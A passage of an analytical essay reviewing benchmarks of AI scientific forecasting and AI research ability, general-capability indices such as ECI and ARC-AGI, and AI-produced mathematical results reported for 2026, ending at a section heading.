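Researchers can't run every experiment, so they often have to guess how one will turn out. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) turns studies published after March 2025 into 405 prediction tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. In each task, the model predicts an experiment's outcome from a description of the setup and the measurements. Without web access, the 15 models tested scored between 14% and 26%. Experts in the relevant subfields scored about 20%.

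These scores were only loosely correlated with scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The correlation was about 0.46, so the exam accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation between models (0.46² ≈ 0.21). Sehwag and colleagues call this correlation strong in one place and moderate in another. With 15 models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.79, so the data are compatible with almost no relation or with a close one. Noise also obscures the true relation, because each model's score has a standard error of about two points and the scores span only twelve.

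The study's experiments are more useful than its correlation, and they indicate that missing facts were not the main obstacle to good predictions. For each task, experts listed the background facts that a good prediction would need. Each model's knowledge already covered more than 70% of them, and supplying the full list raised accuracy by only about three points on average. When models wrote their own background notes, accuracy usually went down.

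The experts' one large advantage was knowing when to trust their own predictions. Their accuracy was about 80% on the outcomes they rated most predictable and about 5% on those they rated least predictable. The models' accuracy was about 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' predictions to skip some experiments, but not the models'.

*ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) reports much more encouraging results. It gave models only the topic and research question of each of 45 recent materials papers and asked them to predict the findings. GPT-5.4 scored about 0.70 on a scale where 1 means that its claims match the paper's. But the grading is far more lenient than SciPredict's. ProjectionBench gives partial credit for each claim in the right direction, while SciPredict's numerical tasks require a value within a set range. GPT-5 also wrote the research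 questions after extracting each paper's hypothesis and procedure, so their wording may hint at the result. ProjectionBench probably measures how well a model predicts the likely direction of a result, while SciPredict measures how well it predicts a specific outcome.

CUSP, a larger test, covers scientific advances instead of single experiments. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) draws 17,429 questions from 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. The questions ask which of four approaches will solve a problem, how the model would solve it, whether a stated result will appear by a certain date, and when it will appear. The table gives each model's scores on advances published after its training data ends.

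| Model | Picking the approach | Designing a method (out of 10) | Whether it will happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 5.04 | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 4.02 | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.9% | 4.18 | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 3.26 | 51.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.6% | 3.86 | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 3.49 | 45.3% |

Across these six models, scores on picking the approach correlate at about 0.8 with scores on designing a method, but at only about 0.2 with scores on judging whether the advance will happen. With six models, a correlation of 0.2 is indistinguishable from zero. Random answers would get 25% on picking the approach and 50% on judging whether the advance will happen, so GPT-5.4 was excellent at picking the approach but did no better than chance at judging whether the advance will happen.

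The yes-or-no questions are weak evidence for Wu and colleagues' conclusion that scientific reasoning doesn't reliably turn into foresight, though the conclusion may be true. GPT-5.4 scored only about one point higher on advances from before its training data ends than on later ones. If a model can't confirm results it may have read about, something other than foresight is limiting its score. Many of the questions are altered versions of real claims, and the alterations may be too subtle. The questions aren't impossible to answer, since people scored 73% on a sample about AI research, against 52.5% for GPT-4o with the same background material. But the people may have partly remembered some of the results, and GPT-4o is an old model.

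All six models also guessed dates that were too late, GPT-5.4 by an average of 9.5 months. Some of this error comes from Wu and colleagues choosing only advances that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who sensibly spreads guesses over the coming years will therefore tend to guess too late on these advances.

### One general ability, and an index built on it

If scores on most tests rise and fall together, a single number might summarize them. Psychologists noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and named the common element *g*, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the term describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. This matters for AGI because a set of models could show a very strong general factor even if all of them lacked some ability that no benchmark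 measures.

Researchers usually look for such a factor in AI with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models, then the next such combination, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. The second favored models that were good at agentic tasks (multi-step work with tools) but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. This profile is the "Claudiness" of the title, named after Anthropic's Claude. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and concluded that standard reporting understates how closely benchmarks are related.

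The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this general factor into a scale, which now draws on 41 benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI fits all three quantities together, so that they reproduce the known scores as well as possible, and sets the units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses no information about release dates or computing power.

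The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 50% on a hard one, and model C scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the formula puts C 20 points above the easy benchmark and 20 points below the hard one. The hard benchmark is then 40 points harder than the easy one, and B is 40 points more capable than A. The method relies heavily on such links. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible combinations.

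Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture a model's abilities. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A more basic problem for measuring research ability is that an index can only summarize the abilities its benchmarks test. If few of them require choosing a problem or judging a surprising result, a high ECI is little evidence that a model can do either.

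### Why a high correlation can mislead

The correlations behind the general factor come from models that differ in age, size and much else, and these differences can produce a strong correlation between unrelated abilities. For example, three generations of models might have average scores on a knowledge test and a research test of (50, 10), (70, 30) and (90, 50). Each generation has four models, one for each combination of scoring five points above or below the generation's average on the two tests. The first generation's scores are therefore (45, 5), (45, 15), (55, 5) and (55, 15). Within a generation, the correlation is zero, and knowing a model's knowledge score doesn't help in guessing its research score.

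Across all twelve models, the generation averages have a variance of (20² + 0² + 20²)/3 ≈ 267 on each test, and the differences within a generation add 25. Only the generation averages move together on the two tests, so the correlation is 267/(267 + 25) ≈ 0.91. If models in the same generation differed by ten points either way instead of five, the correlation would still be 0.73.

On a straight line fitted to the twelve data points, a knowledge score ten points higher goes with a research score nine points higher. But in this example something else, such as more computing power, raised both scores, so training a model only on textbooks would not improve its research ability.

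Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures, that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations because models released years apart differ on almost any task. This problem probably affects the best available figure linking GPQA to practical work. Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores to predict time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. GPQA Diamond accounted for 75% of the variation (*R*² = 0.75) and the combined index for 85%. SWE-bench Verified, whose software problems are much like the tasks behind the time horizons, predicted them less accurately than guessing the average would have. That result could be an accident of small samples, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a benchmark predicts practical ability because its content resembles the work.

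Comparing only models of the same age would remove much of this problem, but such models often have similar scores, so noise can hide a real relation. A better test is to change one thing about a model and measure the effect. In such tests, longer reasoning helps with both exam questions and research problems, while giving models more facts does little to improve their ability to predict experimental results. The reasoning that harder questions require may be most of what carries over from a knowledge test to research.

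### A test that needs little knowledge

Unlike knowledge benchmarks, ARC-AGI is designed to leave knowledge out. Its creator, the AI researcher François Chollet, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is different from intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A developer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in rules. If one player reaches a given level at a game after a hundred matches and another needs ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first learns far more efficiently. A knowledge benchmark measures only skill, and people outside the company that built a system usually don't know how much training it needed to reach that skill.

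Chollet's remedy was a set of unfamiliar puzzles that require only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, which brings the test closer to Chollet's definition.

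Even this safeguard is incomplete, because a developer can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, and a high score then partly reflects that training. ARC-AGI is also less separate from other tests than its design suggests. Epoch AI includes an earlier version in the ECI, where expected scores on it rise from 25% to 72% as a model's index rises from 140 to 150. So models that do better on knowledge tests tend to do better on ARC-AGI too, although this comparison again mixes models of different ages.

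When the ARC Prize Foundation released its *ARC-AGI-3* test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

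By November, the scores no longer supported the argument, plausible in March, that AGI would come late because AI could not learn an unfamiliar game. The adapted setup added 30 points without changing the model, which suggests that the surrounding software had kept the model from using some ability it already had, although the adaptations may also have solved part of the task for it. It is harder to tell whether the rest of the gain reflects a general improvement in learning or practice on similar games. Scores on the previous version rose just as far, from the 3% that Chollet and colleagues reported for OpenAI's o3 in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in the results that Mowshowitz quotes. If the gain is general, models should start well above zero on the next version, before anyone has had time to train for it.

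A forecaster should therefore give little weight to a low score on a new test unless there is reason to think the weakness will last. There may be such a reason for parts of research. Developers can score a game within minutes, so a model can practice it millions of times. Practice at judging which line of research will succeed is much slower, because it can take years to find out whether a judgment was right.

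## Scientific and mathematical results that AI systems have produced

One reason to give AI systems hard exams is to predict whether they will be able to make discoveries. For years there were few AI discoveries to check such predictions against. In 2026 there were hundreds, almost all in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do efficiently.

### Test scores and discoveries by date

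AI's contributions to mathematics in 2025 were mostly small. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and refines programs, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solutions to 23 of them, matched the best on 36 and fell short on the other 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

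The first AI proof that mathematicians treated as a major result came on May 20, 2026, from an unreleased OpenAI model. In 1946 Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model disproved the conjecture by finding an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as *n* to the power 1 + *δ*, for some constant *δ* > 0. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, it found them during a routine evaluation. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and that people substantially improved the result within weeks. In a commentary that OpenAI had requested, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers judged the proof good enough for a top journal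 and wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" (Scientific American, *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*).

| Date | Tests | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 scores 92% on GPQA Diamond | AlphaEvolve's small improvements on 23 problems |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI declares the classic reasoning test obsolete | Unit-distance conjecture disproved |
| August–September 2026 | Best scores reach 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam | Ten long-standing problems; Navier–Stokes with an outside force |
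| October–November 2026 | — | Unique Games Conjecture; Riemann hypothesis; Navier–Stokes without a force; protein designs |

Scores on GPQA were close to the maximum about five months before the unit-distance proof. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the hardest FrontierMath problems about four months after the proof, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam still had room to improve when OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes. A forecaster who waited for all three tests to saturate would therefore have missed the start of these discoveries. The comparison is also uneven because the test scores are mostly from released models, while the discoveries are mostly from unreleased models that may already have scored higher.

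### Navier–Stokes, with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For a fluid of constant density with velocity *u* and pressure *p*, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0,

where *ν* is the viscosity and *f* is any outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to whoever settles whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September, OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth force acts on the fluid. Allowing a force gives the prover some freedom. One can choose a velocity that blows up, put it into the equation and let *f* be whatever is left over. The hard part is choosing the velocity so precisely that the enormous terms cancel and *f* stays smooth.

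According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard a rumor on September 1 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. The model ran as many agents, which could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. Staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up. Nearly 100 agents settled an easier question, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and included the solution to the easier question in their prompts. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

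A group of roughly 10,000 agents produced a proof about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) on this problem, an average of 13 million each. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI says the mathematical ideas in the follow-up prompts came from the agents. People chose the problem, noticed which line of work was succeeding and moved resources to it, much as the head of a laboratory would.

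People had also worked out the general approach. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years constructing flows that blow up under a force, and the agents mainly followed their work, according to The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics*. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, also followed it while using AI tools on related problems. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of their method, as Scientific American reported. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's unpublished work. In its announcement, OpenAI called it unlikely, but not impossible, that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that OpenAI rules out any influence from the prompts Buckmaster wrote in the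 preceding two months. The dispute matters for deciding who deserves credit, but the older human work matters more for forecasting because the agents did not have to find the general approach themselves.

On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that blowup can happen without any outside force, which is a stronger result because with *f* = 0 the terms must cancel exactly. Terence Tao (2026) outlines the method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer builds an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then turns the approximation into an exact solution. Tao describes this as one of the routes mathematicians expected to work. The pair used AI heavily. Their Navier–Stokes proof and a companion proof for fluids without viscosity, written with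 Matei Coiculescu, both have Lean versions. The companion proof is ready for people to read, but the Navier–Stokes paper still needs rewriting.

### The October release and the Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI's next release covered many more problems, with much less effort on each. On October 6, the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, after giving its internal model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public service, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the prompt told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open".

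The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a set of variables, each with *k* possible values, and a list of constraints on pairs of them. In each constraint, each value of one variable allows exactly one value of the other. The conjecture states that, for large enough *k*, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some choice of values satisfies nearly all the constraints from games in which no choice satisfies more than a tiny fraction. This means that no fast method for telling them apart exists unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (P = NP).

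The conjecture matters because many other problems depend on it. One is how to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. The new theorem implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes her first impressions. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant, but she said that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones specialists had been using. In September, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University had said that AI was not yet making the creative leaps that produce new mathematics. Moshkovitz's account is evidence against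 that view, but it is limited, because inventing a device to prove someone else's conjecture is different from inventing a theory or finding a question worth asking.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that a function *ζ*(*s*) of a complex number *s* is zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If it is true, the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √*x* · log *x*.

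In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis, but in the attempt had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a full proof that also covers a broader version of the hypothesis.

The researcher contributed much more than the staff who ran the October problems did. He started Claude on a simpler version of the question, then steered it toward a setting where he thought he could combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end of the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Even so, he said he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in the proof, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths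 mystery*.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof-checking programs. The proof has since shrunk to about 300,000 lines, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

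Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, doubted that any human had been about to find this proof. But months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft of a different proof, written without AI. The draft still has gaps. If he or others can fill them, the problem was within reach of an unaided person in 2026, and AI only solved it sooner.

### Protein designs

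The autumn's most prominent laboratory result was more modest. On November 24, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reported that general-purpose models can design new proteins through reasoning and code, a job usually done by specialized biology models. The proteins were meant to bind, or attach, to chosen target molecules. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in the journal *Nature*.

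A rate of 11% is high enough to be practical. If each design independently has that chance, a laboratory that makes 20 of them has about a 90% chance of getting at least one that binds (1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90). It is less clear how much GPT-6.2 contributed to this rate, because specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. A fair comparison would run those models without GPT-6.2 on the same five targets. Binding is also only an early step toward a drug, since a protein that binds to its target can still be unstable, toxic or ineffective in the body.

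### Why the results came where they did

AI did not make its first discoveries in the subjects whose exams it mastered first, so knowledge scores were not an early signal of discovery. GPQA covers biology, physics and chemistry, but the breakthroughs came in mathematics. The scores also did little to help forecasters. According to Williams, after the Navier–Stokes solution, superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

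Knowledge probably did contribute, though. The unit-distance proof used ideas from a distant field, and Tao's first impression was that the Riemann proof draws on the full power of modern number theory and geometry. Few people know enough to make such connections, and a model that has read most of the literature can try many of them. FrontierMath was also a better indicator of these discoveries than GPQA, since the models that came close to solving all of FrontierMath's problems belonged to the generation that made the discoveries. This is consistent with the narrower claim that scores on a hard test in one field are some indication of research ability in that field.

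Another explanation is that AI succeeded because mathematical results are easy to check and the companies spent heavily on computing. If so, discoveries should cluster in fields where a program can confirm an answer, spread slowly to laboratory science, and require huge budgets. Discoveries so far do cluster in such fields. Easy checking lets developers train a model on large numbers of problems, and lets the model test its own steps as it works. Mowshowitz notes that a large part of the reasoning behind the October results went into verification. In physics, by contrast, only experiments can distinguish between theories that are all consistent on paper. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens on a realistic quantum theory of gravity without success, although the Navier–Stokes proof took about 300 times as many.

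The prediction about budgets has held up badly. In August, an early version of GPT-6 Astra solved ten problems with roughly $2,000 worth of tokens in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Even if each of the 4,000 attempts behind the October release took three hours, they would average about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro for each of the 372 groups of results. Training the model cost vastly more, but that expense is shared across everything the model does. If being able to check answers cheaply matters more than spending on each problem, how far AI can automate AI research will depend a good deal on how much of that research a program can score.

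A skeptic could also argue that companies publish their successes and not their failures, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary research. When OpenAI announced the ten August results, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems the model had failed to solve. If selection explains the record, the success rate should be low once someone counts the failures, and other companies should struggle to match the results.

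If each group of results in the October release corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the 4,000 problems. No mathematician could solve or substantially advance hundreds of open problems in a lifetime. Some of the model's successes were on well-known problems. Mowshowitz cites a ranking of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, and the release dealt with 90 of them.

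Other companies have matched OpenAI. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s and a simpler relative of the P versus NP question. It states that the permanent, a quantity calculated from an *n* × *n* table of numbers, cannot be computed efficiently using additions and multiplications. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) gives the minimum number of operations as exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) in Anthropic's proof and exp(*c*(log *n*)^(5/4)) in OpenAI's, where *c* is a positive constant. Both grow faster than any fixed power of *n*, as the conjecture requires, and the different exponents suggest that the companies found different arguments.

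Selection is therefore a weak explanation of the mathematical results but a good reason for caution about research in general. People had stated every one of these problems precisely, often decades earlier, and had agreed on what would count as a solution, whereas most research begins without a precise problem or an agreed standard for solving it.

A stricter test in mathematics is to have outsiders choose the problems in advance. In February, outside mathematicians did this in a challenge called First Proof, using ten research problems they had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten. Epoch AI has gone further by choosing unsolved problems. Its *About FrontierMath* treats the discoveries up to July 2026 as proof that AI can make important contributions to mathematics, and describes a set of open problems that mathematicians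 have sorted by significance. A separate Epoch AI benchmark consists of 68 problems with no known solution as of August 2026. Models work on them without internet access, using a stored collection of mathematics papers, and submit their proofs in Lean. A success rate far below 9% on this benchmark would suggest that OpenAI's 4,000 problems were unusually easy for AI. This test is best run soon, because solutions will eventually enter training data.

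## Tests in which AI systems do automatically scored AI research

Self-improvement benchmarks consist of AI research problems that a program can score almost as easily as it can check a proof. Each task gives an AI agent (a model that can write and run code) a starting system, a metric to improve and a budget of time, computing power or money. The agent can try any approach the rules allow.

A raw score is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a 20% speed-up of a training program could be an afternoon's work for a good engineer or a real discovery. Some designers pay experts to attempt the same tasks. Others compare agents with a published method or an existing product, which is cheaper but sets a different standard. Experts' attempts show what people can do within the budget, whereas a published method may have taken months to develop and is one of the ideas that worked.

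### RE-Bench

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, released RE-Bench in 2024 with an unusually thorough human comparison. On its seven tasks, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Two of the tasks are to shorten the run time of a training program and to write a faster kernel (a low-level routine for a graphics processor). A third is to repair a model whose internal word representations have been shuffled. A fourth is to predict the best settings for a large training run from experiments that use at most a hundredth of its computing power. The others are to build a language model without division or exponentiation, to train the old model GPT-2 to answer questions, and to write software that helps a weak model solve programming-contest problems.

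Every task comes with a working but poor solution, which scores 0. A strong solution written by the task's designers scores 1, and higher scores are possible. About 82% of the experts' attempts made some progress, and 24% matched or beat the designers' solution.

With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but they gained less from extra time. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agents with 32. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, and one of them wrote a faster kernel than any expert did.

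Short time budgets favor the agents, because people spend much of the first two hours reading unfamiliar code. The 32-hour comparison uses the best result from several separate attempts, such as four eight-hour attempts by different experts. Nobody worked on a task for 32 hours, and one expert with that much time could have built on earlier progress. The budget at which people overtake the agents is more informative than either extreme, and in 2024 it was between two and eight hours. The AI 2027 forecast later used RE-Bench as an input.

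### Competitions and replications

Two older tests from OpenAI cover other parts of AI research. MLE-bench (2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate prediction models, and compares agents with the people on the original leaderboards. OpenAI's best agent at the time did well enough for a medal in about 17% of the competitions. In PaperBench (2025), agents reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, an agent led at first, as on RE-Bench, but people with machine-learning PhDs, or working toward one, overtook it and reached 41% in 48 hours.

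Researchers have since used MLE-bench to study why some agents do better than others, and found in about 11,000 runs that the better agents tended to try more varied ideas. When replicating research, agents now handle the engineering capably but still struggle with much of the science. In one recent system, a small model trained to direct research guides a coding agent built on the far larger GPT-5.5, and the two together do better than the coding agent alone. The small model is unlikely to be the better programmer, so the coding agent probably lacked guidance about what to try.

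### Training models and building the tools for it

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, which turns a base model that only continues a text into an assistant that follows instructions. AI companies do this for every new model. The agent gets one of four small base models, a target benchmark and ten hours on a single H100, a graphics processor for AI work. It can use the internet but receives no training data or starter code.

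In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a Google model better at writing short Python functions. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test problems, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The training timed out after almost six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing-file error, and trained again with 30,000. Its final model solved 37.3% of the test problems, up from zero. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

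The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across the seven target benchmarks. The base models averaged 7.5%, and their developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. Agents' scores rose quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%.

Much of the agent's gain came from simple improvements, though. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models scored 18.1% without training, so prompting alone can produce about two-thirds of the gain. On GPQA, the base models scored 8.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they often failed to answer in the required format. Opus 4.6 raised this score to 25.5%, and this rise to chance level accounts for about a quarter of its total gain under the benchmark's weighting.

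In a few cases, an agent's version of a model beat the developer's own. One agent trained a Google model to call software functions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's version. The agent could sacrifice the model's other abilities, which Google could not do because it was making a model for general use. The software used to run an agent also affected its score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own coding tool and 7.7% in an open-source one.

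*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the research process, with six tasks that each take an agent four to 12 hours. The agent starts from minimal code, has no internet access, and competes against software or training recipes that professionals use. Two of the tasks involve reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.5.

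| Task | Human-built reference | Opus 5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch (prediction error, lower is better) | 14.17 | 12.77 | 1.11 |
| Prepare a base model for reinforcement learning (accuracy afterwards) | 17.5% | 31.9% | 1.82 |
| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning (problems solved) | 53.9% | 53.3% | 0.99 |
| Run a large model for many users (simulated income per processor-hour) | $8.18 | $11.52 | 1.41 |
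| Write the software that lets a model act as a coding agent (task score) | 0.438 | 0.468 | 1.07 |
| Share a group of processors among 28 models (service score) | 0.460 | 0.510 | 1.11 |

The benchmark's overall score, the Singularity-Index, is the average of the six ratios. Opus 5.5 scored 1.25, and the other ten agents averaged 0.60. Opus 5, the previous version, scored 0.80, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.97 with a fifth of Opus 5.5's model fees.

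An average of such different ratios is hard to interpret, because a 10% lower prediction error and a 10% higher income are not equal achievements. Opus 5.5's average also depends heavily on the second task and falls to 1.14 without it. Its lead on the coding-agent software depends on a single run. That task includes two bug-fixing problems, each attempted with three different models. Opus 5.5's software succeeded in three of these six runs and the reference software in two. With one fewer success, Opus 5.5 would have scored about 0.40 and lost to the reference.

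The human comparison is also weaker than on RE-Bench, because no expert attempted the tasks under the same limits. Large teams built the reference software for general use, while the agent could tailor its software to one metric. Building a competitive system from almost nothing in 12 hours is still impressive. But Zhou and colleagues go too far when they suggest that Opus 5.5 "may have the skills needed to reach the singularity". The language models that the best agents trained from scratch had fewer than 1.5 billion parameters, and people chose every goal and metric.

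### Finding a new method

An agent can do well on all of these tasks by applying known techniques skillfully. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests for new ideas. It uses the code from five papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025, with each paper's new method removed but the data, scoring programs and older methods left in place. An agent had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor to devise its own method and beat the older ones. Because the papers are recent, the agent's model is less likely to have seen the answer in training.

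An agent based on GPT-5 beat the older methods in one of 15 runs. In that run, it also beat the new method that the paper had introduced. On average it produced valid results for only 26.5% of the sub-tasks, and its progress leveled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues partly blame impatience, poor use of time and too much confidence in weak hypotheses. With 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.2% to 32%, so the agent might succeed occasionally, but not reliably. GPT-5 is now an old model, but newer agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

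Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests newer models with far more computing power. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better post-training technique. The test compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

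On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training, and part of the gain came from changes outside the scope of the task. At equal training time, the changes within scope achieved 15%, and they seem to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not help.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having an idea and carrying it out remain bottlenecks. This conflicts somewhat with the evidence from replication, where agents seemed to need direction more than engineering skill. The difference may come from how hard SDPO is to get working.

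SDPO is also a demanding standard because it is an idea that succeeded. Many human teams given 3,000 processor-hours would find nothing as good, though nobody has measured how many. Two leading models failed to match one published success, which doesn't show that they are worse than a typical researcher. A test with several target methods, and with human teams working under the same budget, would be much more informative.

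### The expenditure horizon

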